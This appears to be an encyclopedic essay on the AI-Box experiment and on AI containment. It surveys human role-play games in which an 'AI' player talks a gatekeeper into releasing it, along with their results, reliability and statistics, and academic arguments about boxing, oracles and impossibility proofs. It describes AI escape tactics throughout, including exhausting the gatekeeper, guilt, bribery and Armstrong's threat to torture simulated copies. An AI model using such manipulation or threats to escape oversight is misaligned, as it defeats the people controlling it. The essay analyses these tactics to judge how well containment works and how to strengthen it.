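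Players repeatedly mention the role of knowledge about the gatekeeper. Tuxedage said he tailored a high proportion of his arguments to SoundLogic, and he advised people never to play with friends, because friends know too much and feel too much sympathy. Pinkgothic had collected personal details about Tarwedge as a last resort, but never used them and thought they would have backfired.

Sympathy mattered more in that game, and it depends on immersion. A gatekeeper has to take the story seriously before he can feel sorry for a character in it or guilty about how he is treating that character. This is why Tuxedage regretted the improvised argument that broke the mood, and why the anonymous gatekeeper was most at risk of losing once he began to care about the discussion. Tuxedage mostly advises gatekeepers to stay detached. He tells them to decide beforehand that they will not release the AI,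 set the pace themselves, give half-hearted answers to hard questions and drop out of character when they need to.

A laboratory could prevent some of this. One commenter on Tuxedage's post proposed scheduled breaks, a delay before any release, and a second gatekeeper, unknown to the AI, who reads the transcripts. Pinkgothic thought Tarwedge would make a great gatekeeper in real life, where he could step away and talk to other people. Someone else replied to the commenter that a better mind than Tuxedage's could keep up the pressure through any number of breaks. No game tested whether these safeguards would work, since every gatekeeper who released the AI did so alone and in one sitting.

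### An attempt to win without arguing

Before pinkgothic's game, a player called Khoth had published a different kind of log. One reader called it the best public argument from the AI's side until then, though not a convincing one, and believed the approach had won once. He then described it as "a degenerate approach", meaning that it exploited the rules. Someone who appears to have been Khoth replied that, as far as he knew, it had never won.

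Pinkgothic found the log funny and a little cruel. They admired the player for being willing to annoy his partner and for resisting the urge to check up on him, and noted that he admitted in the log to feeling "kind of bad about it". These remarks suggest that the method made the compulsory hours miserable for the gatekeeper instead of giving him a reason to release an AI. Pinkgothic thought the method could work only out of character, if at all, and concluded that it might be easier to win on a technicality than in the intended spirit of the game.

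When the log of a game is secret, a true report that the gatekeeper let the AI out may still be very weak evidence about containment. The AI player may have won by exhausting the gatekeeper's patience, whereas a real gatekeeper could end the conversation and go home.

### Why the games give no release rate

These are the games by other players for which the accounts give at least the players and the result:

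| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Rules and money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | MixedNuts | Yudkowsky's rules | Not released, about six hours |
| 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Yudkowsky's rules | AI player conceded after 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Tuxedage rules; $20 to play, $40 for a release | Released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | Tuxedage rules, but the gatekeeper decides the facts; $300 to play, $750 for a release | Not released, 2 hours 30 minutes |
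| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Tuxedage rules; $300 to play, $750 for a release | Not released, five hours |
| Late 2013 | Tuxedage | DEA7TH | Played over Skype | Released |
| Late 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Not reported | Released |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | Tuxedage rules, agreed scenario; no money | Released, 2 hours 32 minutes |
| 2024 | Ra | datawitch | Yudkowsky's rules with small changes; no money | Released, about four hours |

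Five of these nine games ended in a release. Adding Yudkowsky's five games brings the total to eight out of fourteen. This figure is no use for estimating how often an AI player gets out, because it depends almost entirely on which games somebody happened to write up.

Many of the missing games seem to be wins for the gatekeeper. SoundLogic had an unspecified number of these wins before he met Tuxedage. Tuxedage also recalled seeing at least four or five open logs by 2013, all gatekeeper wins and therefore, he thought, not very interesting. Adding just those games to the table would bring the share in which the AI was released below half. A commenter on datawitch's post said they had won as gatekeeper without reporting it, and wondered how many others had done the same because the result seemed so predictable. The table also omits at least one AI win, by a player who later deleted his account.

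The largest series is missing too. According to the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, Justin Corwin ran 26 trials, nearly twice as many as all the games just counted. He approached the gatekeepers himself and set no time limit, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers came to him. The site reports only that both men got out on many occasions but not all. A LessWrong reader remembered a series, possibly this one, in which a fundamentalist Christian woman refused even to discuss release past a certain point and everyone else gave in. But he called his own memory "extremely fallible", so his account is not reliable enough to supply a figure.

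A complete list wouldn't solve the problem either. Tuxedage played in seven of the nine games in the table, so the results partly reflect one man's talent and stamina. The people who play the AI tend to think they can win, and the gatekeepers are often curious enough to pay for a game. Gatekeepers who are most confident of winning may never find an opponent. Under datawitch's post, one commenter offered to play gatekeeper at odds of ten to one, staking at least $10,000, and predicted that nobody would accept.

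## What can be concluded from games with secret logs

Yudkowsky made secrecy a condition of the first game before anyone knew how it would end. If he got out, he didn't want to argue afterwards with people who had read the log and would have played it differently. In July 2002 a list member called Zero Powers asked to see the conversations, and Yudkowsky refused. He expected readers of a log to say that it wouldn't have convinced them. While they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would have "a harder time logicking themselves into believing it wouldn't happen to them". (He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", which was presumably a joke.)

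The protocol page also gives privacy as a reason for keeping the logs secret, so that neither player has to worry about real-life embarrassment over the AI player's trickery or the gatekeeper's obstinacy. Datawitch, who let the AI out in 2024, defended the rule similarly, saying the conversation contained a lot they wouldn't want on a public forum and would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. A reader of Datawitch's post thought publication would give the gatekeeper a huge incentive to refuse, since nobody wants to be known as gullible for letting the AI out.

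At least one reader of pinkgothic's winning log objected that it wouldn't have convinced them, as Yudkowsky had expected. But this objection is sometimes sound. If a gatekeeper gave in for a reason peculiar to him or to the game, other people might have refused, and they can't check this if the log is secret.

Yudkowsky called the results anecdotal and left readers to decide, according to their philosophy of science, whether that was better than no evidence. Results can be a little better than ordinary anecdotes if players follow his suggestions. He suggests that they publicly announce the game and the handicap in advance, and that the loser report the result in a message, signed digitally if the loser is a gatekeeper who has a digital signature. The announcement makes it hard to keep quiet about a game that went badly, and the signature confirms who sent the report, but neither is evidence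 of why the gatekeeper gave in.

### Whether the players faked it

Ron Garret made the bluntest accusation, in the 2008 comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He imagined the AI player telling the gatekeeper that they both know this is fake, that the player has just sent the gatekeeper $500, and that he will send another $500 if the gatekeeper reports a release. Garret thought a bribe like this was overwhelmingly the more likely explanation. He greatly respected Yudkowsky, but thought that simply assuming he was honest was exactly the kind of bias the blog existed to overcome.

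When Garret suggested that Russell Wallace might be Yudkowsky under another name, Wallace pointed out that he hadn't let the AI out. Another commenter wondered how far ahead Yudkowsky would have had to plan to invent the first two gatekeepers and make them believable. After five minutes of checking, the commenter found traces of Nathan Russell elsewhere.

Carl Shulman, the gatekeeper in the third game, gave a better reply to the charge of collusion. He asked why Yudkowsky, if he had arranged his wins, would have gone on to play two more games with large outside stakes and lost them. The losses suggest that Yudkowsky thought he could win and was wrong, and, as Shulman noted, that he had no "persuasive superpower". Shulman's reply is a good answer to the suspicion that Yudkowsky and his gatekeepers agreed on the results beforehand. It is weaker against Garret's story, in which Yudkowsky makes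 an offer during the game, because some gatekeepers might have accepted the offer and others refused.

The protocol forbids such an offer, and Yudkowsky says on the same page that he voluntarily obeyed the AI player's half of it in both of the first games. Readers have only his word for this. *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), a post on LessWrong, objected that an AI player could threaten to have the gatekeeper's family killed, or to tell the gatekeeper's friends that he was a rapist. Someone replied that the rules exclude such threats, and they do specifically mention hiring a gang of thugs. The poster answered that he couldn't be rationally convinced of anything that happened in the chat until he saw it. Another reader pointed out that seeing it might not help, because someone could give him a fake log.

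One sceptic on LessWrong thought the games should change people's minds about as much as a television show by Derren Brown, a magician who specialises in mind control. Brown may have some of the skills he claims, but he has trouble convincing viewers that his volunteers are not in on the trick. The comparison is fair to the first two games but fits the later ones less well, because the person playing the AI reported two losses and then stopped playing, which a magician would be unlikely to do.

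### Why an honest gatekeeper might give in

Even if nobody lied about the result, a release may be poor evidence of what a real AI could achieve. The most popular explanation in 2008 was that the gatekeeper wanted to publicise AI risk. A commenter called Silas reasoned that a gatekeeper would knowingly give up money and look gullible only if he thought the reported result would do some good. In a longer version by another commenter, the AI player first convinces the gatekeeper that a real superintelligence would always get out, using methods no human player has. Reporting a refusal would then mislead people about a danger to everyone, so the gatekeeper should give up his ten dollars, report a release and never explain it.

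That commenter thought the argument would work on him, but admitted that it could persuade only people who already believed boxes fail. Russell and McFadzean had said the opposite, so Yudkowsky would have had to change their minds about real AIs first. That would have conceded the point of the bet, but nobody would have released the AI in the story. Wallace's assurance about cheap tricks directly answered Silas, who reasonably replied that he didn't know what Wallace would count as a cheap trick. Garret found the publicity theory compelling but noticed that it didn't explain Yudkowsky's later worries about ethics, because this argument isn't obviously unethical. Unless those worries were an act, they are probably the best evidence against the theory, at least for the later games.

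The gatekeepers may not have cared about the money, as Shulman had meant not to, since ten or twenty dollars is little reason to hold out for hours. But indifference only removes a reason to refuse. It doesn't explain why a gatekeeper would say yes when saying no is easier and less embarrassing. A gatekeeper curious about Yudkowsky's methods might say yes if he thought a stubborn refusal would spoil the demonstration, although Shulman did not say that curiosity had led him to do so.

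A gatekeeper may also have become so absorbed in the story that he did what his character would do. This seems to have mattered in pinkgothic's game. Wallace, however, was deeply absorbed and still held out. He wrote that he had no attention to spare for the thousands of dollars he stood to lose, and was so immersed that he would probably have worked an earthquake into the scene before leaving the keyboard. He treated the question of releasing the AI seriously throughout but was never on the verge of doing it. Immersion also does not obviously make a release less relevant to real AI, because a real guard would not need to pretend that the prisoner existed.

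The gatekeeper's duty to keep talking is a more serious difference between the game and a laboratory. A LessWrong critic argued that it lets the AI player abuse the gatekeeper until he can't bear to stay, or overwhelm him with arguments that he would need time or outside help to assess. Under the protocol, if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player may announce that a week has passed and carry on. The gatekeeper can demand that the AI answer advice from imaginary friends, but he can't consult anyone outside the game. He therefore gets none of the benefit of a delay, which is one of the easiest precautions a laboratory could take.

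However, the duty to keep talking doesn't explain every release, since McFadzean stayed long after he was free to leave. He may have been too tired or too involved to think of leaving, but it is at least as likely that he had become interested in the conversation.

The remaining explanation is that Yudkowsky did persuade people. One commenter, trying to deduce how, ruled out a general method of controlling people, since the Singularity Institute would then never have to look for donors. He also ruled out a sound argument, because Yudkowsky would have accepted it himself and stopped worrying about gatekeepers who gave in. He thought Yudkowsky must have put gatekeepers in a position where they would rather release the AI, knowing it was wrong, than admit that they would refuse. But his reason for ruling out a sound argument is doubtful, because the AI player decides the facts of the story.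 There could be a sound argument for releasing that particular AI which Yudkowsky would reject for any real one.

Another commenter thought Yudkowsky probably spent the two hours pushing the gatekeeper out of his comfort zone, until quite weak reasoning let him give in without losing face. He therefore thought people were wrong to look for a clever argument. This is a guess, but it fits what Yudkowsky later wrote about ethics and consent, and it would explain why both players might want the log kept private. If it is right, a calm reader might find a published log unconvincing, as Yudkowsky had predicted, even though the gatekeeper was really persuaded.

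### Whether real money makes the game more realistic

Shulman suspected that Yudkowsky couldn't win against anyone with a meaningful motive outside the game, whether money or status. He thought Yudkowsky became overconfident after their game, accepted the other expensive challenges and lost. Shulman said he would bet against Yudkowsky in any such game, even if the gatekeeper only wanted to boast of winning. He made an exception for players who had handed the money to a third party before the game, presumably because they would feel less pressure to protect it.

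If Shulman is right, the releases look much less alarming, because a gatekeeper in a real laboratory would have far more to lose than $5,000. One LessWrong reader complained that Shulman should have played someone guarding a potentially dangerous AI, for whom the stakes would have been enormous, however Shulman felt about the money.

Someone replied that a player with a bet outside the story always has a reason to refuse, even when he thinks release is right, while his character would have no reason to refuse once he believed release was best for his world. On this view, the game is most realistic without money, provided the gatekeeper can take the story seriously. Shulman agreed that real stakes were "something of a two-edged sword", because the benefits of releasing a safe AI would be as real as the dangers of releasing a bad one.

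Which side is right depends on what the real gatekeeper's job is. If he guards an oracle AI that nobody intends to release, a bet that punishes every release gives the player roughly the right incentive. If he is supposed to release the AI once he knows it is safe, the same bet rewards the player for ignoring good evidence of safety. To reproduce that job, the players would have to agree on how to decide whether the AI was safe, and pay the gatekeeper both for releasing a safe AI and for keeping a dangerous one in, a payment scheme that none of the reported games used.

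Playing for more money also changed the AI player's incentives. One of the 2008 commenters quoted Benjamin Franklin's warning that between equal players "he that loves money most shall lose", because anxiety spoils his play. Yudkowsky admitted that the money tempted him, so it is hard to tell whether the higher stakes made the gatekeepers more resistant or made him play worse.

### What five games can show

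Suppose for the moment that the reports are true and each game is a separate trial with the same chance of release, *p*. The chance of at least three releases in five games is then

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The terms cover exactly three, exactly four and all five releases, and the 10 is the number of ways to choose which three games end in one. Small values of *p* make Yudkowsky's record very surprising:

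| True chance of release in each game | Chance of at least three releases in five |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | About 1 in 860 |
| 10% | About 1 in 120 |
| 25% | About 1 in 10 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 |

A LessWrong commenter argued that the result was statistically significant even with only five games. He was right, but the result rules out only the view that a release is nearly impossible. The exact 95% confidence interval for the release rate, given three releases in five games, is about 15% to 95%. The record is therefore consistent with Yudkowsky getting out in a small minority of games or in nearly all of them.

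He also stopped because he was losing, rather than after a number of games fixed in advance. If his rule had been to stop after the second loss, a true release rate of 1% would produce three or more releases in about one series in 250,000, so his way of stopping doesn't help the sceptic's case.

A bigger weakness is that the calculation doesn't distinguish honest persuasion from anything else that produces a reported release. Suppose a reader thought beforehand that there was one chance in 1,000 that Yudkowsky would stage the results. That is a hundred times the one-in-100,000 chance of a run of luck at a true rate of 1%, so after hearing of the three releases the reader should find staging far more plausible than luck. But if the reader also gave a 5% chance to the idea that a skilled human gets out about half the time, that explanation would be about 25 times as probable as staging. Garret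 and Yudkowsky's admirers could accept the same arithmetic and still disagree, because they started with different views of Yudkowsky and of how persuadable people are.

The results are also weak evidence about whether money mattered. If it made no difference, Yudkowsky's two losses would both fall among the three expensive games three times in ten. Shulman's indifference is a reason to count his game with the cheap ones, in which case Yudkowsky won all three cheap games and lost both expensive ones. Even that split would arise by chance one time in ten, because only one of the ten ways to place two losses among five games puts both in the two expensive games.

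Even that gives Shulman's theory too much credit, because he explained his indifference after the results were known. The same division separates the first three games from the last two, so anything else that changed after the third game, including the overconfidence Shulman suspected, fits the results as well as money does.

### How to learn more from a game

If a gatekeeper made a serious case for refusing in the public interview that Finney proposed, he could not easily claim later that he had never cared. But a public promise to refuse would also give him a reputation to protect, which is the kind of outside motive that Shulman thought would defeat Yudkowsky. A release after such an interview would therefore be more impressive, but if the gatekeeper refused, it would be harder to tell why.

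Yudkowsky already sets a weaker test of commitment on his protocol page, where he says he plays only against people who advocate using a box to contain a transhuman AI and who cannot imagine how such an AI could persuade them. He apparently relaxed this policy for the expensive games.

A trusted third party who read the log could address most suspicions of cheating. A commenter on datawitch's post proposed that such a reader answer only a few questions, such as whether the AI player offered a real bribe and whether the gatekeeper gave in to spread the word about AI safety. This would protect the players' privacy and keep critics from scrutinizing the winning argument. Tuxedage did something similar by letting former opponents vouch for his games. Yudkowsky's page proposes a third-party judge who follows the chat, but only for a variant in which the AI may win by getting the gatekeeper to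 accept a disguised means of escape. His reasons for secrecy don't seem to rule out a discreet judge in the ordinary game. Such a judge could report that nobody paid a bribe, but would have more trouble saying whether the gatekeeper had acted for his own reasons or his character's.

Publishing the whole log would let everyone make that judgement. Some players have done so, and LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* lists a log of a game between MileyCyrus and Dorikka. A LessWrong critic noted that publication might also make later games more realistic, because a laboratory would probably train its gatekeepers on earlier attempts. In 2008 a commenter who was about to play the AI said he had found an approach that would stop working if he explained it. He lost the game. Someone later replied that if explaining the approach would defeat it, every AI researcher ought to hear about it. Another reader worried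 that people who knew one trick would overestimate their protection against others. That is a real danger, but it seems a poor reason to leave gatekeepers unprepared for a trick that has already worked.

Replacing the single gatekeeper with a committee would make the game more like a laboratory. In one variant on Yudkowsky's page, the AI must persuade all or most of a group. In another, each member can open the box alone but is allowed to only if the others agree. The AI may speak to any member in secret, and that member may tell the others what it said, truthfully or not. Yudkowsky thought these games would need much more time than he had, and left them to anyone who wanted to try.

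The AI's chance of escape would depend heavily on how many gatekeepers had to agree to open the box. If each of three gatekeepers independently had an even chance of agreeing, the AI would get out one time in eight if it needed all three, and seven times in eight if it needed only one. Real colleagues would not decide independently, since they could warn each other or give in together, and only actual games could show which happened more often.

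### The claim that the games refute

Yudkowsky wanted to refute people who couldn't imagine anything that would convince them against their will. If the reports are honest, he succeeded, because at least two people who were sure they would refuse gave in to a human with a text channel and a few hours. A person's certainty that he would refuse is therefore not a safe basis for containment. A far more capable mind could presumably persuade the same people under the same rules.

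The games don't show that every gatekeeper can be persuaded, or how often an AI would succeed against trained staff who can take a day off and consult each other. They also didn't test whether an AI could escape by technical means or cause harm through its answers. Concluding that containment fails in general because some gatekeepers can be persuaded requires a separate argument. Shulman let the AI out but still favoured containment where it made sense. He expected it to work better on modestly superintelligent systems than on stronger ones, and said that nearly everyone he had talked to about it at the Singularity Institute and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also supported some form of it.

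## Theoretical arguments about containment

The general argument against boxes needs several steps beyond the games. Writers on the subject rarely set them all out in one place, but it runs roughly like this:

1. A box is useful only if the AI inside it can get information to people.
2. Text from the AI has some chance of persuading the person who reads it to release the AI.
3. A more capable AI has a higher chance.
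4. People who find the AI useful will consult it again and again.
5. A release therefore becomes likely sooner or later.

The argument covers only persuasion, not technical breaches or harm through answers.

### A box that nobody can look into

David Chalmers, a philosopher known mainly for his work on consciousness, argued that a box must let some information out to be useful. He was initially more hopeful about containment. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about a talk he gave, reports that he expected simulated evolution to produce machines far more intelligent than people. He thought this route was the most plausible and also the safest, because people could create and monitor the virtual world where the machines evolved.

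Chalmers called the ideal form of containment a "leakproof singularity", where "singularity" means the rapid growth in machine intelligence that might follow once machines design their own successors. Under his "no red pills" rule, nothing an AI did inside its virtual world would get it out. The rule is named after the pill in *The Matrix* that lets people leave a simulated world.

In 2010 David Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof singularity was "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI is useful to people only if it affects them in some way, and they must at least be able to observe it. When they observe it, information passes from the virtual world to people who can let the AI out.

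Chalmers argued that banning conversation with an AI wouldn't be enough to contain it, because an AI with access to human texts could work out much of human psychology and then behave in whatever way would make its observers let it out. The designers would also have to stop information getting in, by not talking to the AI, telling it nothing about people, and removing any quirk from its virtual world that hinted at a designer. Otherwise, the world's inhabitants might start looking for their creators' weaknesses. Even with these precautions, he thought a superintelligence might well find clues that the designers had missed.

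These precautions make the AI less useful. An AI that has never heard of human beings can't give them much advice about a disease or a war. Developers of language models break Chalmers's rule during training by giving the models an enormous amount of human writing.

A box needs a channel to be useful, but its builders can choose how many to open. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a post from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, applies this to the people studying the AI, who might want another tool for inspecting its internal workings or another colleague to help. The post treats each addition as a new channel through which the AI could manipulate someone, and warns that the expected harm may exceed the scientific benefit.

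### What a cleverer prisoner could do

The games support the claim that text can persuade a confident gatekeeper, though they give no usable figure for how often. They did not test the claim that a more capable AI would succeed more often. Chalmers thought a superintelligence would find such persuasion straightforward, because it could reverse-engineer human psychology and calculate which messages would get it access. He wrote, "If it wants to escape, it almost certainly will."

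This assumes that for nearly every gatekeeper some message exists that would work, and that the AI can find it from what it knows about them. This is plausible for most people, but nobody has shown it for everyone. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, another post on boxing, points out that prison guards don't often release prisoners voluntarily, even prisoners cleverer than they are. It suggests that the games may have used the wrong guards, because people who think hard about strange AI scenarios and are unusually willing to change their minds when they hear an argument may be especially unsuitable as gatekeepers.

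The advice about choosing gatekeepers is good. The comparison with prisons is less reassuring, because the gap in intelligence between a guard and a clever prisoner is tiny compared with the one Chalmers had in mind. Some guards who would never let a prisoner out have smuggled in phones, and giving a boxed AI a phone could amount to releasing it.

An AI with no power outside its box might also try to persuade its gatekeeper with a threat. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who worked for years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted a thought experiment on LessWrong in which an AI has failed to persuade its gatekeeper, Dave, who is about to leave. The AI tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him inside itself. It will start each copy in the exact situation he was in five minutes ago and, if the copy refuses to release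 it, torture that copy for a thousand subjective years. Then it asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

If the AI runs *N* copies of Dave and he thinks he is equally likely to be any of them or the original, his chance of being the original is 1/(*N* + 1). With several million copies, he should be almost sure that he is inside the machine and about to decide his own fate. The threat can work even if he cares only about himself. Pinkgothic's AI made its gatekeeper feel guilty about copies of the AI, whereas Armstrong's makes Dave afraid that he is a copy himself.

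Dave has several good replies. The AI would need enough computing power to run millions of human minds, which its builders could refuse to supply. It would also need to know far more about his brain than a text chat is likely to reveal. Torturing the copies after he refuses would gain it nothing, and if Dave were known for ignoring threats, it would have little reason to make one. He has also just learned that the AI is hostile, and he can switch it off. If it thinks a million times faster than he does, as Drexler estimated for electronic brains, a thousand subjective years would take nearly nine hours, so a prompt shutdown would prevent almost all of the torture.

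The gatekeeper still has to think of these replies while reading a terrifying threat, and trust them enough to act on them. A laboratory could help by working through such threats with its gatekeepers in advance and telling them to end the session whenever the AI makes one.

### A hundred conversations

Suppose that every conversation has the same chance *p* of ending in a release, whatever happened in the others. The chance of at least one release in *n* conversations is then

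1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the chance that a gatekeeper releases the AI in any one conversation, is 1%, the chance of release over 100 conversations is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and it passes one half at the 69th. Better gatekeepers only postpone the problem, because even if *p* is 0.1%, the chance reaches 63% after 1,000 conversations, which a popular oracle might have in an afternoon. Nobody knows the real value of *p* for a superintelligence, but under this formula release becomes likely for any fixed value above zero if people keep talking to the AI.

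Real conversations wouldn't be independent of one another. Suppose that one gatekeeper in a hundred would release the AI in the first conversation and the other ninety-nine never would. A laboratory that picked one gatekeeper at random and had him talk to the AI a hundred times would face a 1% chance of release. If it used a hundred gatekeepers for one conversation each, the chance would be 63% again. In this example the risk depends only on the number of gatekeepers, however many conversations each of them has.

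The staff can also respond to what they see. Suppose each conversation has a 1% chance of ending in release and a 19% chance of ending in permanent shutdown because the staff catch the AI trying to manipulate them. The total chance of release never exceeds 1 in 20, however many conversations take place, because a shutdown is nineteen times as likely to come first. This is a serious gap in the argument that release is inevitable. But a capable AI might foresee the shutdown and behave perfectly until it had a good chance of success, so a long clean record would not prove that the risk was low.

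A second gatekeeper seems to help even more, at the cost of one extra salary. If both must agree to release the AI, and each independently has a 1% chance of giving in, the chance of release in one conversation falls to one in 10,000. Over 100 conversations it is about 1%, compared with 63% for a single gatekeeper.

That result depends on the word "independently". If the first gatekeeper has given in, the second is probably more likely than usual to give in too, and the risk rises quickly with that likelihood:

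| Chance that the second gatekeeper gives in if the first has | Chance of release in one conversation | Chance of release in 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 39% |
| 100% | 1% | 63% |

There are several reasons to expect the gatekeepers to fail together. They face the same AI, which can reuse whatever worked on the first. The laboratory probably hired them for similar qualities and gave them the same training. The first gatekeeper, once convinced, may argue the AI's case to a colleague who trusts him. If the AI offers an apparent cure for a disease, both will feel pressure to let it help.

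A laboratory could choose two gatekeepers with very different backgrounds and keep them apart, though then they couldn't warn each other. It would also need to enforce the rule that both must agree before the AI is released. A second gatekeeper who could open the box alone would raise the chance of release over 100 conversations from 63% to 87%.

### What the academic proposals recommend

Academic writers on containment generally recommended it without expecting it to work forever. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) thought that the builders of an oracle AI should always isolate it physically, but that this would not be enough. They were also generally pessimistic about the other methods they reviewed.

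*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong's follow-up, concedes that oracles are "not particularly safe". People could be caught by traps in the answers, give in to manipulation, or become dependent on the oracle. Dependence is a danger even if the AI never tries to escape, since a society that consults it about everything may eventually be unable to check its answers or do without them.

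Armstrong nevertheless called oracles "strictly safer than general AIs", and thought people could add many further precautions. He is surely right about two systems with the same abilities and goals, since an unrestricted AI can answer questions and also do other things. But people might trust an oracle more than they would an unrestricted AI, or build a more powerful oracle because they thought the box made it safe.

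In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to fix Chalmers's leakproof design by proposing a more secure confinement protocol. He claimed only that the protocol "might delay" harm from AI while people enjoyed its benefits. He considered Yudkowsky's games unscientific and designed to show that confinement was impossible.

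One of his suggestions was to let the AI answer only yes or no. A hundred such answers carry 100 bits of information, about as much as twelve characters of ordinary computer text, so the AI would find it very hard to plead for freedom or threaten anyone. The restriction offers much less protection against harmful answers, since a single wrong bit is enough to cause harm if the question is whether a new virus is safe to release.

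Yampolskiy also advised people never to let an AI out of the box. Yet in *The AI containment problem*, an essay for a general audience, he wrote that long-term, secure confinement was unlikely to be possible. The two views are compatible if the purpose of a box is to gain time, but his advice doesn't settle how people should use that time.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) separates capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which tries to give it goals that people find acceptable. Capability control includes boxing, giving the AI poor hardware or data, setting tripwires that shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous, and making it depend on rewards that people control.

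Bostrom found weaknesses in every method. An AI that works for rewards may not trust people to deliver them, and even a minimal communication channel can't guarantee safety. He regarded capability control as a temporary help at best, because unless people plan to confine a superintelligence forever, they must eventually get its goals right. In 2002, by contrast, the main attraction of the box was that it might let people postpone the problem of goals.

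### The attempt to prove that containment is impossible

Other writers have argued that boxes would probably fail, but *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) claimed to prove mathematically that total containment is impossible in principle. The proof rests on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applied it to itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted, so the procedure would be wrong about that program.

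Alfonseca and his co-authors reasoned from there as follows:

1. A superintelligent machine runs a program *R* on an input *D*, the state of the world, and acts on the result. It is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would harm people and lets it act otherwise.
2. The strategy needs a test, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and always says correctly whether running *R* on *D* would harm people.
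3. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and, if that finishes, runs a routine that harms people. *T* cannot hurt anyone because it runs in isolation. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if *T* halts.
4. Apply the Harm test to HaltHarm. If the answer is yes, *T* halts; if it is no, *T* runs for ever. The test would solve the halting problem for every program, which Turing proved impossible, so no such test exists.
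5. A superintelligence can simulate any program and has at least one harmful action available to it. Containing it would therefore require the impossible test.

The first four steps are sound. They are also not new, according to *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published the following month. Henry Gordon Rice had already shown in 1953 that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program does, and harming people is one such behaviour.

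CSER objected to the paper drawing conclusions about a particular AI from a result about arbitrary programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable, despite Rice's theorem. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers need to understand only the program they are building, and they can write it in a way that makes it easier to check.

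The fifth step assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, which is supposed to block this reply. CSER answered that engineers could in principle build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Besides, an AI that could run any program would not necessarily be likely to do so. Turing observed that a person with pencil and paper can work through any program by hand, but people have reasons for choosing what to calculate. Alfonseca and colleagues thought that restricted programs would be too weak to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may be right about current checking methods, but that is an engineering claim that the theorem does not establish.

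The paper's own example, the busy beaver, turned out to favour CSER. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before halting, on a very simple type of computer. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021 mathematicians knew them only for machines with fewer than five internal states, and the paper mentioned about forty five-state machines whose behaviour nobody had settled. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of them and proved that the leading five-state candidate was the busy beaver. The general problem remains undecidable, however, and the effort needed for one tiny case suggests that checking a superintelligence could be far beyond anyone's ability.

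The definition of "containable" is also strict. The strategy must stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act in every other case. A checker that blocks anything it can't prove harmless could prevent all the harm, but it would fail the definition because it would also block some harmless actions. At the extreme, a checker that blocks everything is trivial to write. The theorem shows that perfect safety is impossible without some loss of usefulness, which is close to what Chalmers had argued without mathematics.

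The theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues is about whether experts could be certain that releasing a superintelligence was safe, although the paper's title suggests a result about whether a box could hold it. Before the proof, the paper asks readers to suppose that people can confine a superintelligence perfectly while experts decide whether to let it out. The proof itself assumes that an isolated program can't hurt anyone. The result is a serious problem for anyone who plans to open the box one day, but not for someone who runs an oracle, never intends to release it and can reject doubtful answers without serious loss.

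Alfonseca and colleagues' paper is also more qualified than its title in other places. The 2016 draft says that "such containment" is impossible, while the published version says "total containment" and adds a paragraph acknowledging that approximate solutions would at best leave an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Operators of nuclear power stations already accept a small but positive error rate.

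Publicity for the paper left out this qualification. *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, from IMDEA Networks, the Spanish institute where one of the co-authors worked, said that it "would not be possible to control" such an AI. Manuel Alfonseca himself was more relaxed, telling Yuan (2021), a reporter for the technology site Synced, that people might never build even a human-level AI, in which case the theorem would be "just a theoretical exercise".

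The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk warned that complex programs can have unintended consequences and called this a great potential source of risk. But showing that containment will fail still requires arguments about particular systems, gatekeepers and safeguards.

### Containment as one layer among several

Several people who expected a superintelligence to escape still wanted to confine AI systems. Chalmers thought virtual worlds would probably contain early systems for a while and were almost certainly safer than giving those systems bodies. People could slow the simulation down while they studied it, then allow limited communication, and only later grant access to the outside world. He was less willing to switch the simulation off, because doing so would be a form of genocide if the AIs inside were conscious.

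*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy, gives a more practical reason. Prudent developers will test an AI before they use it, but testing one at least as intelligent as a person may be unsafe, so they need a contained place to run it. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) later wrote guidelines for building sandboxes, isolated computing environments that keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside. They promised only a "certain level of safety" against leaks, manipulation and cyberattacks.

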